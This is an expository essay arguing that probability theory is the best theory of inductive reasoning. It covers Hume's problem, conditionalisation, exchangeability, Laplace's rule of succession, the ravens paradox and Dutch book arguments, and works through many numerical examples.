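# Why probability is held to be the best theory of inductive reasoning

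## What does it mean to treat probability as a theory of inductive reasoning?

Inductive reasoning is reasoning whose premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, might expect the next one to be black. The evidence is good, but the next raven could still be white. In deductive reasoning, the premises guarantee the conclusion. If all ravens are black and this bird is a raven, then this bird is black, and anyone who accepts the premises but denies the conclusion contradicts themselves.

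Bayesian epistemology is an attempt to make the theory of induction about as exact as the theory of deduction. Bayesians hold that belief comes in degrees, called credences, which they measure from 0 to 1. A person who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Bayesians also hold that credences should obey the laws of probability, and that people should update them on new evidence by one rule, conditionalisation.

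Any theory of induction has to allow for new information removing inductive support. A valid deduction stays valid whatever else the reasoner learns. But although learning that a bird is a raven makes it probable that the bird is black, learning that it also comes from a brood of albinos takes that support away. The economist Keynes (1921), in *The Meaning of Probability*, compared "probable" to "distant", since a place is distant only from somewhere else and a proposition is probable only in relation to some body of knowledge.

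### Hume's problem

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), asked what reasoning takes us from observed cases to unobserved ones. Bread has nourished us so far, for example, and we expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume argued that we cannot prove this from ideas alone, because we can conceive without contradiction that the course of nature will change. We cannot show it from experience either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using one here would be "going in a circle". He attributed the inference to custom, a habit of mind, and did not advise anyone to stop trusting experience. Scholars still dispute whether he meant that induction is unjustified or only that a faculty of reason does not produce it, though *The Problem of Induction*, a survey of the debate, notes that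 most readers have taken him for a sceptic.

Hume observed that we expect little from one trial and a great deal from a hundred similar ones, and he could find no process of reasoning that would draw such different conclusions from instances that are all alike. Probability theory does supply a calculation in which confidence grows with the number of instances. Hume's first argument rules out an a priori proof (one that makes no appeal to observation) that the next loaf *will* nourish, but it does not obviously rule out an a priori proof that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. Some replies to Hume rely on this possibility, and whether they succeed depends on which probabilities a reasoner may start from.

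### The laws of probability

Write P(A) for the probability of a proposition A. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard axioms in 1933. Stated for propositions, they are:

1. P(A) ≥ 0. No proposition has a negative probability.
2. P(T) = 1 if T is a logical truth, such as "it will rain or it will not".
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

The familiar rules of probability follow from these axioms. For instance, A and not-A cannot both be true, and "A or not-A" is a logical truth, so P(A) + P(not-A) = 1. Kolmogorov also extended the third axiom to infinite series of propositions. That extension is controversial, and Bruno de Finetti, a founder of modern Bayesianism, rejected it.

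The probability of one proposition given another comes from the ratio formula:

P(A|B) = P(A & B) / P(B), provided P(B) > 0.

The conditional probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that falls on cases where A is also true. With a fair die, the probability of a 1 given an odd number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3.

Bayes' theorem takes one more step. By the ratio formula, P(H & E) equals P(H|E) × P(E), and it also equals P(E|H) × P(H). Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(E) gives:

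P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

For a hypothesis H and evidence E, P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, P(E|H) is its likelihood, and P(H|E) is its posterior probability. The theorem lets us calculate how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence from how probable the evidence is given the hypothesis, but it also requires a prior. The denominator is the average probability of E under H and not-H, weighted by their prior probabilities: P(E) = P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not-H) × P(not-H).

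The mathematics of probability is not by itself a theory of reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* gives the example of a factory whose three engines make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, of which 4, 2 and 4 per cent are faulty. Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.6 that a faulty item came from the third engine. Counting gives the same answer, since the engines make 40, 40 and 120 faulty items. Someone can accept this calculation without holding any view about rational belief. Bayesians go further and claim that the same arithmetic governs how confident someone should be that Einstein was right.

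### What the numbers measure

The axioms do not determine what a probability is. The fraction of a cake's mass in each slice satisfies all three axioms, but nobody considers mass a kind of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes several concepts called probability, and the deepest division among them is between physical and epistemic interpretations.

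Suppose you know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but you have no idea which. It is sensible to say that the probability of it landing heads is one half, and also sensible to say that it is either 0 or 1, but you don't know which. The first answer gives an epistemic probability, which depends on your evidence and would jump to 1 if you saw a head on one face. The second gives a physical probability, which depends on the coin itself and would stay the same after you saw the face.

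On the physical reading, probabilities are features of the world, such as frequencies (how often coins of this type land heads) or chances (the tendency of this set-up to produce heads). A theory of inductive reasoning also needs epistemic probabilities, which measure how well the evidence supports a hypothesis. Evidence can support general relativity, for example, even though the theory isn't something that comes true in some proportion of trials. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has pointed out that physical and epistemic probabilities can differ, since the evidence so far may count heavily against a conjectured law whose physical chance of holding is 1.

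Those who accept epistemic probabilities disagree about what determines them. On the logical view, which Keynes defended, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis is an objective fact. A person's premises depend on their circumstances, but what is probable given those premises does not depend on anyone's opinion. Broad (1922), reviewing Keynes's book, compared this relation to implication, saying that belief in p justifies an equally strong belief in q when p implies q, and a weaker belief in q in countless other cases. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later tried to compute these degrees of support from the structure of a formal language.

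The subjective view began as a reply to Keynes. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, said in 1926 that he could not perceive the logical relations Keynes described, and he noted that other people disagreed about them. For Ramsey, and later for de Finetti, a probability is a particular person's credence, which one can try to measure by the prices at which the person would bet. Rationality requires a person's credences to be consistent with one another, and on the strictest version of this view it places no further limits on the credences they start with.

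The logical and subjective views of probability treat disagreement differently. If two people have the same evidence and different credences, then on Keynes's logical view at least one of them is in error. On de Finetti's subjective view, both could be rational. But the subjective view also allows opinions most of us would call crazy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is certain that a particular sentence rules the universe. The logical view holds that there is a uniquely correct degree of support, but its defenders have not agreed on how to find it. Many Bayesians now take a position in between, starting from Ramsey's subjective view and adding constraints that rule out the wilder opinions.

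### Two norms

The camps still share a core, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states as two norms. Below, c(H) is a person's credence in H, and c(H|E) is their conditional credence, meaning their credence in H on the supposition that E is true.

The first norm, probabilism, is that a person's credences at any one time should obey the laws of probability. Someone with credence 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain violates this norm, because the two credences should sum to 1.

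Conditionalisation, the second norm, governs change. If a person learns exactly E, meaning E and nothing stronger, then

new c(H) = old c(H|E), provided old c(E) > 0.

A more concrete way to carry out the same instruction is to list the possibilities with their credences, set the credence of every possibility that E excludes to zero, and multiply the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. This factor is 1/c(E), so the procedure agrees with the ratio formula.

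The second step has some appeal of its own. If E is true in two possibilities, E by itself gives no reason to favour one over the other, so a person who was twice as confident in the first as in the second should stay twice as confident. Conditionalisation preserves all such ratios.

The second norm does not follow from the first, and it is not the same as Bayes' theorem. Suppose that on Monday a person's c(H|E) is 0.9. On Tuesday they learn E, and their credence in H drops to 0.2 while their credence in not-H rises to 0.8. Their credences obey the axioms on both days. Bayes' theorem relates credences held at the same time, and the axioms don't limit how Tuesday's credences may differ from Monday's. Anyone who thinks this person has made a mistake needs a separate argument.

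### Two urns

For example, suppose three quarters of the balls in urn A are black and the rest are white, while in urn B one quarter are black. Someone puts one of the urns in front of you, and your credence that it is A is 1/2. You mix the balls, draw one without looking into the urn, and see that it is black.

There are four possibilities before the draw. Your credence in "urn A and a black ball" is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and you calculate your credences in the other three the same way.

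| Possibility | Before the draw | Zero the excluded | Rescale the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn A, black ball | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Urn A, white ball | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Urn B, black ball | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Urn B, white ball | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining credences add up to 1/2, so rescaling doubles them, and your credence in urn A becomes 0.75. If you then put the ball back, mix again, and draw a second black ball, the old posterior becomes the new prior. Your credence in "urn A and black" is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and in "urn B and black" it is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. These add up to 10/16, so dividing by 10/16 raises your credence in urn A to 0.9.

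The pattern is quicker to see in odds. A black ball is three times as probable from urn A as from urn B, so each black draw multiplies the odds on A by three, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1. A white draw divides them by three, so one black and one white, in either order, leave the odds unchanged.

Your credence that the next ball will be black also rises, from 0.5 before any draws to 0.625 after one black draw and 0.7 after two. This is the growth of confidence with repeated instances that puzzled Hume. The calculation doesn't refute him, because it gave zero credence to the urn's contents changing between draws, and so assumed, for urns, the uniformity whose basis he was asking about.

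The calculation also assumed that your credence in drawing a black ball, supposing that the urn is A, should be 3/4. The axioms don't require this; they would allow 0.01. The number comes from a further principle, which the American philosopher David Lewis set out in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). Lewis held that we should believe in objective chance as well as subjective credence, since science needs both and neither can replace the other. He connected them with what he called the Principal Principle. Roughly, if you know that the chance of an event is x, your credence in the event should be x. A random draw from urn A has a 3/4 chance of producing a black ball, so the likelihood c(black|A) should also be 3/4.

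The teaching notes *Lewis on chance* reproduce an exact version of the principle. Here A is any proposition, X is the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and E is any further evidence admissible at t. The function c is a reasonable initial credence function, meaning one that a rational person could have before getting any evidence. Then c(A | E & X) = x. Evidence is inadmissible if it bears on the outcome other than through its chance. For example, if you have already seen a fair coin land heads, that evidence is inadmissible, and your credence in heads should be 1, whatever its chance was before the toss.

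The Principal Principle thus adds to the two norms by connecting the physical reading of probability to the epistemic one. It also makes the urns an unusually easy case. Two people who began with different credences in urn A would still have to agree on the likelihoods, and hence that each black ball triples the odds. If a fair coin had decided which urn to bring out, the principle would also fix the prior at 1/2. Few hypotheses outside games of chance have both their likelihoods and their priors fixed in this way.

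### Two senses of "best"

Calling probability the best theory of inductive reasoning could mean that it is the best justified, in that there are good arguments for having credences that obey the two norms, and these arguments don't depend on our existing habits. Or it could mean that the theory best explains good reasoning, in that many practices we already admire in scientists, detectives or doctors follow from the norms. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability theory and epistemology* (1998) reports support of both kinds. For the first, betting arguments aim to show that people who break the norms and act on their credences are liable to frustrate their own preferences. For the second, Bayesians have traced various parts of scientific method back to the norms.

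Neither claim is about how people actually think, and psychologists have found that people often violate the laws of probability badly. Establishing one claim also does not establish the other. Some critics hold that the norms are so weak that almost any reasoning can be made to satisfy them, which would undermine the explanatory claim but not the betting arguments. Conversely, even a perfect match between the norms and the best scientific practice would not answer someone who, like Hume, asked what justified the practice. Because "best" is a comparison, both claims have to be tested against rival theories as well as on their own merits. These rivals include theories of belief change that do not use degrees of belief.

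## How does conditionalisation reproduce good inductive reasoning?

People had good habits of inductive reasoning long before anyone wrote down the norms of probabilism and conditionalisation. For example, scientists trust a theory more when its predictions come true, especially when nobody else expected them to. According to the argument from applications, one reason to accept these norms is that they support many of these habits, although nobody built the habits into them. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, follows the philosopher John Earman in asking only that a theory of evidence explain the success of the maxims that deserve endorsement, not that it support everything scientists say about method.

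### Confirmation as a rise in probability

Bayesians say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if c(H|E) is greater than c(H), and disconfirms H if c(H|E) is smaller. If the two are equal, E is irrelevant to H. This sense of "confirm" is weaker than the everyday one, in which to confirm something is to establish it.

Evidence can confirm a hypothesis and still leave it improbable. Eagle uses the records of about 1.7 million mammograms, of which 0.6 per cent came from women with cancer. Among the 194,668 abnormal results, 8,529 came from women with cancer, or 4.4 per cent. An abnormal result confirms the hypothesis that a woman has cancer, since it makes this about seven times as probable, but she still probably doesn't have it. Conversely, a conclusion can be probable even though the evidence given doesn't support it. The survey article *Inductive Logic* takes an example from the philosopher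 Brian Skyrms. It is very probable that no man will live to be 2,000, but news of a healthy man in Cleveland aged 1,999 years and 11 months would count against it.

There are several measures of how much a piece of evidence confirms a hypothesis. They all give the same answer about whether it does, but they can differ on which of two hypotheses it confirms more. Suppose you draw a card from a shuffled pack and learn that it is a spade. Your credence that it is black rises from 1/2 to 1, and your credence that it is the ace of spades rises from 1/52 to 1/13. If you measure confirmation by the difference between posterior and prior, "black" gained more. If you measure it by their ratio, the ace gained more, even though the evidence proves that the card is black.

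### Successful predictions

Suppose H entails E, so that c(E|H) = 1. Bayes' theorem then reduces to

c(H|E) = c(H) / c(E).

If you were not already certain of E, then c(E) is below 1, so dividing by it raises your credence in H. The lower c(E) was, the larger the rise. In the table below, the prior for H is 0.1 in both cases, but E is likely in one and surprising in the other.

| Possibility | c(E) = 0.8: before | after | c(E) = 0.2: before | after |
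|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and E | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| not-H and E | 0.7 | 0.875 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| not-H and not-E | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Learning E rules out only the last row, where E is false. The more surprising E was, the more probability that row held, so the more H's probability rises.

Einstein's general theory of relativity entails that a massive body such as the Sun bends light. Eddington's two expeditions observed the bending during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, and the result surprised physicists, who took it as strong support for the theory. By conditionalisation, a physicist who beforehand gave the theory a credence of 0.1 and the bending a credence of 0.2 should have raised their credence in the theory to 0.5. If they had instead given the bending a credence of 0.8, their credence in the theory should have risen only to 0.125.

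In deductive logic, it is a fallacy to infer "H is true" from "H entails E" and "E is true". Conditionalising on E does, however, make H more probable. If the prediction fails, H is incompatible with the evidence and its probability falls to zero, which matches the weight that the philosopher Karl Popper gave to refutation. In practice, scientists usually need further assumptions to derive a prediction, and it may fail because one of those assumptions is false.

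The arithmetic needs care when a prediction is very surprising. In 1846 the French astronomer Le Verrier used Newton's mechanics and irregularities in the motion of Uranus to predict where an unknown planet would be, and astronomers found Neptune there. Eagle, following the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, puts the credence in finding a planet within one degree of the predicted place at 1/180, and so multiplies the credence in Newton's mechanics by 180. But a hypothesis can't be more probable than something it entails, so this only works if the prior for Newton's mechanics was 1/180 or less, and in 1846 it was surely far higher. The figure of 1/180 is better read as the probability of the discovery if the mechanics behind the prediction were wrong. The discovery then multiplies the odds on Newton's mechanics by 180, which takes someone who began at even odds to a credence of 0.994.

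The same reasoning explains why scientists want varied evidence. Suppose your prior for "all swans are white" is 0.1, and that if it is false you give each swan you meet a 0.5 chance of being white. One white swan raises your credence to 0.18. A second white swan from another country, whose colour you take to be independent of the first's, raises it to 0.31. But a second swan from the same pond is probably a relative of the first. If you were 95 per cent sure that it would match even if the hypothesis was false, seeing that it is white raises your credence only to 0.19.

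### From a sample to the next case

In these examples the hypothesis entailed the evidence. Generalising from a sample is harder, because "the next raven will be black" doesn't entail anything about the ravens we have already seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two norms alone therefore don't determine whether a hundred black ravens should raise or lower our credence that the next one is black.

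De Finetti found a further condition that does. Credences about a series of observations are exchangeable if they depend only on how many outcomes of each kind the series contains, and not on their order. Your credences about draws from the urn in the previous section are exchangeable if you replace the ball after each draw. Your credence in drawing black, black, white is 1/2 × 9/64 + 1/2 × 3/64, or 3/32, and your credence in white, black, black is the same. The draws are not independent in your credences, though, since you learn about the urn from each one.

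Around 1930 de Finetti proved what is now called his representation theorem. Suppose that your credences are exchangeable over a series of yes-or-no observations that could go on for ever. Then they are exactly the credences of someone who thinks that every observation has the same chance q of a "yes", independently of the others, but who is unsure what q is. In symbols, your credence in any particular series with k yeses and m noes is the average of

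q^k × (1 − q)^m,

weighted by how probable each value of q is. De Finetti did not believe in objective chances, and the theorem let him do without them. Someone who merely thinks that the order of the observations is irrelevant will reason as if they were estimating an unknown chance.

Your credence that the first raven is black is the average of q, and your credence that the first two are both black is the average of q². After you see one black raven, your credence that the second is black is therefore the average of q² divided by the average of q. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so this is higher than your original credence, or equal to it if you were already certain of the value of q. The same reasoning applies to every further black raven.

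The condition that the series could go on for ever is necessary. If an urn holds one black and one white ball and you draw both, your credences are exchangeable, but drawing the black ball first makes you certain that the next will be white. Exchangeability is also a substantive opinion about ravens. Someone who expects ravens to turn white next year does not have exchangeable credences, but can still satisfy both norms. So Hume's question of what entitles us to expect uniformity becomes the question of what entitles us to exchangeable credences.

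To get an actual number, you also need a prior over q. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally probable. The average of q^n is then 1/(n+1), which is your credence that the first n ravens will all be black. Your credence that the first n+1 will all be black is 1/(n+2). Dividing the second by the first gives Laplace's rule of succession: after n black ravens and no others, your credence that the next one is black should be

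(n + 1) / (n + 2).

This is 2/3 after one raven, 11/12 after ten, and 101/102, or about 0.99, after a hundred.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keynes objected that the rule of succession contradicts itself, because it begins by treating the event's probability as unknown, with every value equally likely, but then assigns the event a probability of exactly 1/2 before any observations. Distinguishing physical from epistemic probability resolves the objection. The unknown quantity is a physical probability, or chance, while the 1/2 is an epistemic probability, or credence, obtained by averaging over the possible values of that chance.

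A more serious problem is that Laplace's prior gives almost no support to general laws. After 100 black ravens, the credence that the next 100 will all be black is 101/201, or about a half. The credence that every raven in an unlimited series will be black is zero, because spreading credence evenly over all values of q leaves none for the single value q = 1. To learn that all ravens are black, you have to give that hypothesis some credence at the start. For example, if you give it 0.1 and spread the other 0.9 evenly over q, then after 100 black ravens your credence in it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/101), or about 0.92. As Keynes had stated, credence in a law approaches 1 as instances accumulate if the law has a positive prior and if the probability of an unbroken run of instances, supposing the law is false, approaches zero as the run gets longer.

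Traditional accounts of induction would have the reasoner accept that all ravens are black, whereas the Bayesian calculation ends with a credence of 0.92 in that hypothesis. One could add a rule for turning high credences into beliefs, but Jeffrey argued in 1970 that it is better to do without acceptance. On this view, a theory of induction is complete once it specifies how evidence should change credences, and whether to call the result a belief is at most secondary.

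### Simplicity

Suppose you toss a coin 10 times and get a particular sequence with 5 heads. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. A more flexible one is that it has some unknown bias, with every bias equally probable. The simpler hypothesis fits this result perfectly, but the flexible one includes a bias of 1/2 and can also fit any other result, so it may seem that the evidence can't favour the simpler one.

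Suppose a coin lands heads 5 times in 10 tosses. If the coin is fair, every sequence of 10 tosses has probability 1/1024. If its bias is unknown, with a uniform prior, each possible number of heads from 0 to 10 has probability 1/11. There are 252 sequences with exactly 5 heads, so each of them has probability 1/(11 × 252), or 1/2772. The observed sequence is therefore about 2.7 times as probable if the coin is fair. Someone who gave the two hypotheses equal priors should have a credence of 0.73 that the coin is fair after conditionalising on the sequence.

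The flexible hypothesis has a lower likelihood because its likelihood is an average over all the biases it allows. A bias of 1/2 gives the sequence a probability of 1/1024, as a fair coin does, but every other bias gives it less. A bias of 0.9 towards heads makes the sequence about 165 times less probable than a fair coin does. A flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many possible results, so it gains less when any one of them occurs. If there had been 9 heads, the likelihoods would have favoured the unknown bias by about 9 to 1.

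Comparing the hypotheses by their best fit to the data would never favour the fair coin, because some bias always fits at least as well as 1/2 does. In the Bayesian calculation, the penalty for flexibility follows from the laws of probability, without a separate rule favouring simplicity.

Likelihoods don't account for every preference for simple theories. Newton believed in absolute space and supposed that the centre of the solar system was at rest in it. A rival theory says that it moves through absolute space at some constant velocity, and this makes exactly the same observable predictions. No evidence can separate the two, so anyone who prefers Newton's version must have given it a higher prior. Eagle accepts this, and says that people find contrived alternatives implausible from the start. (Whether a theory that explains well deserves extra credence is a separate question.)

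In another of Eagle's cases, even priors can't favour Newton's theory over the hypothesis "either Newton's theory is true, or everything looks just as if it were". This hypothesis follows from Newton's theory, so it can't be less probable. If we still prefer to assert Newton's theory, the reason must be something other than probability. Eagle suggests that we prefer it because it is more informative.

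### The paradox of the ravens

The philosopher Carl Hempel showed in the 1940s that two plausible principles about evidence together have the odd consequence that a white shoe confirms "all ravens are black". The first, named after Jean Nicod, is that instances of a generalisation confirm it, so a black raven confirms "all ravens are black". The second is that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms anything logically equivalent to it. A white shoe is an instance of "all non-black things are non-ravens", which is equivalent to "all ravens are black", so it confirms both.

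The usual Bayesian reply is that a white shoe does confirm the hypothesis that all ravens are black, but so slightly that we mistake it for no confirmation. Suppose you give credence 1/4 to each of four hypotheses: that none, a third, two thirds or all of the ravens are black. You then pick an object at random from everything. If it is a black raven, your credence that all ravens are black doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5. If it is a non-black thing that isn't a raven, that also supports the hypothesis, because the object could have been a white raven. But if non-black things outnumber ravens by a billion to one, your credence rises only from 0.25 to about 0.250000000125.

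This calculation assumes that your credence that the object is a raven, and your credence that it is non-black, don't depend on whether all ravens are black. The philosopher Peter Vranas complained that Bayesians had given no good argument for assumptions like these. Fitelson and Hawthorne, in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, showed that the comparison between ravens and shoes doesn't need them. It is enough, for instance, that you think a random object is more likely to be non-black than to be a raven, and by the same factor whether or not all ravens are black. A black raven then confirms the hypothesis more than a white shoe does. The difference can be small for a single observation, but it grows with repeated observations. If you think 95 per cent of ravens would be black even if the hypothesis were false, 100 black ravens raise its odds about 169 times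 as much as 100 non-black non-ravens do.

The probabilistic treatment also shows that Nicod's principle is false as a general rule. The statistician I. J. Good imagined knowing that the world contains either 100 ravens, all black, and a million other birds, or 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. You pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as probable in the world with the white raven, so if you began at even odds, your credence that all ravens are black should fall from 0.5 to about 0.09.

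Karmon (2026), in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?*, argues that the usual reply fails because it considers only one shoe at a time. If non-black things outnumber ravens by a billion to one, we should expect to see about a billion of them for every raven, and a billion tiny confirmations can add up to a large one. Karmon measures support by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that support from separate observations can be added. Suppose you think that, if not all ravens are black, half of them are. Then a black raven provides 0.69 units of support, and the non-black non-ravens you see per black raven together provide about 0.5. For the non-black non-ravens to provide less than 1 per cent of the total support, you would have to think that, if not all ravens are black, a given raven is less likely to be black than you are to win the lottery six times in a row. Karmon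 concludes that white shoes must be completely irrelevant to the colour of ravens, and that probability alone can't explain why.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on treating everything we see as a random draw from the universe. Drawing billions of non-black objects at random and finding no ravens would be good evidence that there are few or no non-black ravens. Karmon finds it absurd that a grandmother who had never seen a raven could have better evidence about their colour than a grandchild who had. But someone who has seen billions of objects and no raven of any colour has probably not been drawing at random. People indoors would see shoes and no ravens whatever colour ravens were, so seeing shoes there doesn't test the hypothesis. Karmon regards biased sampling as a separate issue from the paradox, but it gives a probabilistic reason why indoor ornithology fails, without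 requiring a randomly drawn white shoe to be irrelevant.

### How much came from the priors

The philosopher Clark Glymour is one of the critics who think that the norms fit almost any reasoning. Since Bayesians can choose credences to suit each case, he wrote, "we learn nothing from this agreement". Eagle replies that every inductive practice relies on prior assumptions, that the Bayesian account has the virtue of making them explicit, and that its success across many cases is some evidence for it, though not conclusive.

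Of these results, the one about successful predictions is least vulnerable to Glymour's objection. When a hypothesis's prediction comes true, your credence in the hypothesis rises whatever your priors, and only the size of the rise depends on them. This holds provided that you were not already certain about the hypothesis or the prediction. Evidence that was known before the theory existed does not meet this condition, a problem discussed in a later section.

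Generalising from a sample depends on much more. For a hundred black ravens to raise your credence that the next one is black, you needed exchangeable credences and some uncertainty about q. You also needed Laplace's uniform prior to get a credence of exactly 101/102. The ravens could support "all ravens are black" only under a different prior, which gave that law a credence of 0.1.

The coin result also depended on a uniform prior, this time over the possible biases. If the rival hypothesis had been that the bias lies somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55, the fair coin would have been favoured by only about 1.02 to 1. The raven result depended on credences about how common ravens and non-black things are, and Good's example shows that with different credences, a black raven can be evidence that some ravens are not black.

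## Why should degrees of belief obey the laws of probability?

The calculations in the last section all assumed that a person's credences obey the laws of probability. Their results may make that assumption attractive, but they don't explain what is wrong with breaking those laws, as the person in the earlier example does by having credence 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain. The best-known explanation is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, even though each is acceptable by the person's own credences. According to the argument, people are exposed to Dutch books if and only if they break the laws of probability.

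### Credences as prices

Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. If you are certain of rain, the ticket is worth $100 to you, and if you are certain of no rain, it is worth nothing. In between, the natural price is $100 times your credence, so a credence of 0.75 makes the ticket worth $75. This is your fair price, meaning that you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for that amount. (A later section considers people whose buying and selling prices differ.)

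Someone with credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain would pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and $30 for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that if they buy both, they spend $105 and get back $100, losing $5 whether or not it rains.

| | It rains | It doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket, bought for $75 | +$25 | −$75 |
| No-rain ticket, bought for $30 | −$30 | +$70 |
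| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

They pay a bookie $105 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out $100, so they lose $5 whatever the weather. The bookie needs no special knowledge about rain. If their credences had been 0.75 and 0.20, the bookie would have bought both tickets from them for $95 and collected $100.

The philosopher Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the general argument in numbered premises. Slightly simplified, they are:

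1. Your credence in a proposition is your fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it is true.
2. If a set of prices breaks the laws of probability, then there is a Dutch book made up of bets at those prices.
3. If there is a Dutch book at your prices, you are exposed to a sure loss.
4. If you are exposed to a sure loss in this way, you are irrational.

It follows that you are irrational if your credences break the laws of probability. Premise 2 is a mathematical result, the Dutch book theorem, and the disputes are about the other three premises.

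### The theorem

To prove the theorem, we need a book against each way of breaking the axioms. Suppose first that your price for some ticket is negative, say minus 10 cents. Then you would pay someone 10 cents to take the ticket, and you might later owe them $1 as well. Next, suppose your price for a ticket on a logical truth is not $1. This ticket is certain to pay $1, so a bookie buys it from you if your price is lower and sells it to you if your price is higher, and you lose the difference either way.

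The remaining law is additivity. Let H1 and H2 be propositions that cannot both be true, and let your prices for $1 tickets be q1 for H1, q2 for H2, and r for "H1 or H2". Suppose r is less than q1 + q2. The bookie sells you the tickets on H1 and H2 and buys the ticket on "H1 or H2" from you. You have paid q1 + q2 and received r, so you are down by q1 + q2 − r before the bets are settled.

| | Your two tickets pay you | You owe on "H1 or H2" |
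|---|---|---|
| H1 is true | $1 | $1 |
| H2 is true | $1 | $1 |
| Neither is true | $0 | $0 |

In every case, what you receive cancels what you owe, so you never recover the initial loss. If r is greater than q1 + q2, the bookie reverses all three trades, and you lose r − (q1 + q2). You avoid a sure loss from these trades only if r equals q1 + q2, as the additivity axiom requires.

The same method gives the ratio formula for conditional credence. De Finetti considered bets that are called off if some condition fails. For example, suppose a ticket pays $1 if a die shows 1 and nothing if it shows 3 or 5, but refunds its price, x, if the number is even. Owning this ticket is the same as owning a $1 ticket on "1" and a ticket that pays x on "even". If the die is fair, your prices for those two tickets are 1/6 and x/2. So x = 1/6 + x/2, which makes x = 1/3, your credence in a 1 given an odd number.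 For any A and B, the same reasoning gives c(A|B) = c(A & B) / c(B), and anyone with a different price for the conditional ticket is open to a Dutch book.

A blog post, *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, presents a geometrical proof, due to de Finetti, that covers every violation at once. The proof plots your credence in rain on one axis and your credence in no rain on the other. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the credences that obey the laws are the points on the straight line between them. The point (0.75, 0.30) lies off this line, and the nearest point on it is (0.725, 0.275). The gap is 0.025 on each axis, so the book contains equal bets on rain and on no rain. Scaling these up to $100 tickets gives the book in the first table. For any point off the line, the gap gives a set of bets that loses you money whether or not it rains, and no such set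 exists for a point on the line.

### The converse theorem

Premises 1 to 4 don't rule out that people whose credences obey the laws of probability are also exposed to sure losses. If they were, exposure would be no reason to obey the laws. Hájek points out that everyone who breaks the laws of probability will eventually die, which is no reason to obey them, since people who obey them die too. So the argument also needs the converse theorem, that if your prices obey the laws of probability, no set of bets at those prices guarantees you a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved this independently in 1955.

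The proof uses the average of your possible gains and losses, weighted by your credences. If you buy or sell a ticket at your fair price, this average is zero. When your credences obey the laws of probability, the average for a set of bets is the sum of the averages for each bet, which is also zero. If you lost money in every possible case, the average would be negative, so there must be some case in which you don't lose.

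The theorem covers only finite sets of bets made at one time. A person whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability on both Monday and Tuesday can still be certain to lose over the two days because of how they changed their beliefs in between. The next section discusses such changes.

### What Ramsey and de Finetti claimed

In his 1926 paper *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey started from preferences and mentioned the book only in passing. If someone's credences broke the laws of probability, he wrote, their choices would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered to them, "which would be absurd", and a cunning bettor could then make a book against them. He concluded that the laws of probability are laws of consistency, which extend logic from full beliefs to partial ones. He also sketched what philosophers now call a representation theorem. If your preferences meet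 certain conditions, such as preferring x to z whenever you prefer x to y and y to z, then you choose as if maximising expected utility, using credences that obey the laws of probability. Utility measures how much each outcome matters to you, and expected utility is its average, weighted by your credences.

De Finetti reached the idea of the Dutch book independently and gave it a much larger role. He called a set of credences coherent if no Dutch book can be made against it, and he showed that the coherent credences are the ones that obey the laws of probability. Many philosophers read him as defining a credence as a betting price. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that de Finetti meant betting only as a way of measuring opinions that people already have. He notes that de Finetti worried about bookies giving people reasons to hide their real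 opinions, a worry that would make no sense if an opinion were nothing more than a price.

### Refusing to bet

People with incoherent credences may never meet a clever bookie, or they may hate gambling, and they can always keep their money by turning the bets down. Hájek compares the threat of a Dutch book to the threat of a painful death in Venice. Only people who go to Venice can die there, but that is no reason to stay away unless such a death is likely enough to worry about.

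Ramsey's answer was that we are betting all our lives, since anyone who goes to the station is betting that the train will run. This is a good reason to think that credences matter to action, but the railway company isn't trying to exploit people whose credences are incoherent. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter therefore imagined a forced bet, where you must announce prices and an opponent decides which side of each bet you take. Here it is clearly in your interest to announce prices that obey the laws of probability. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that this only shows which prices you should announce, not that your credences must match them.

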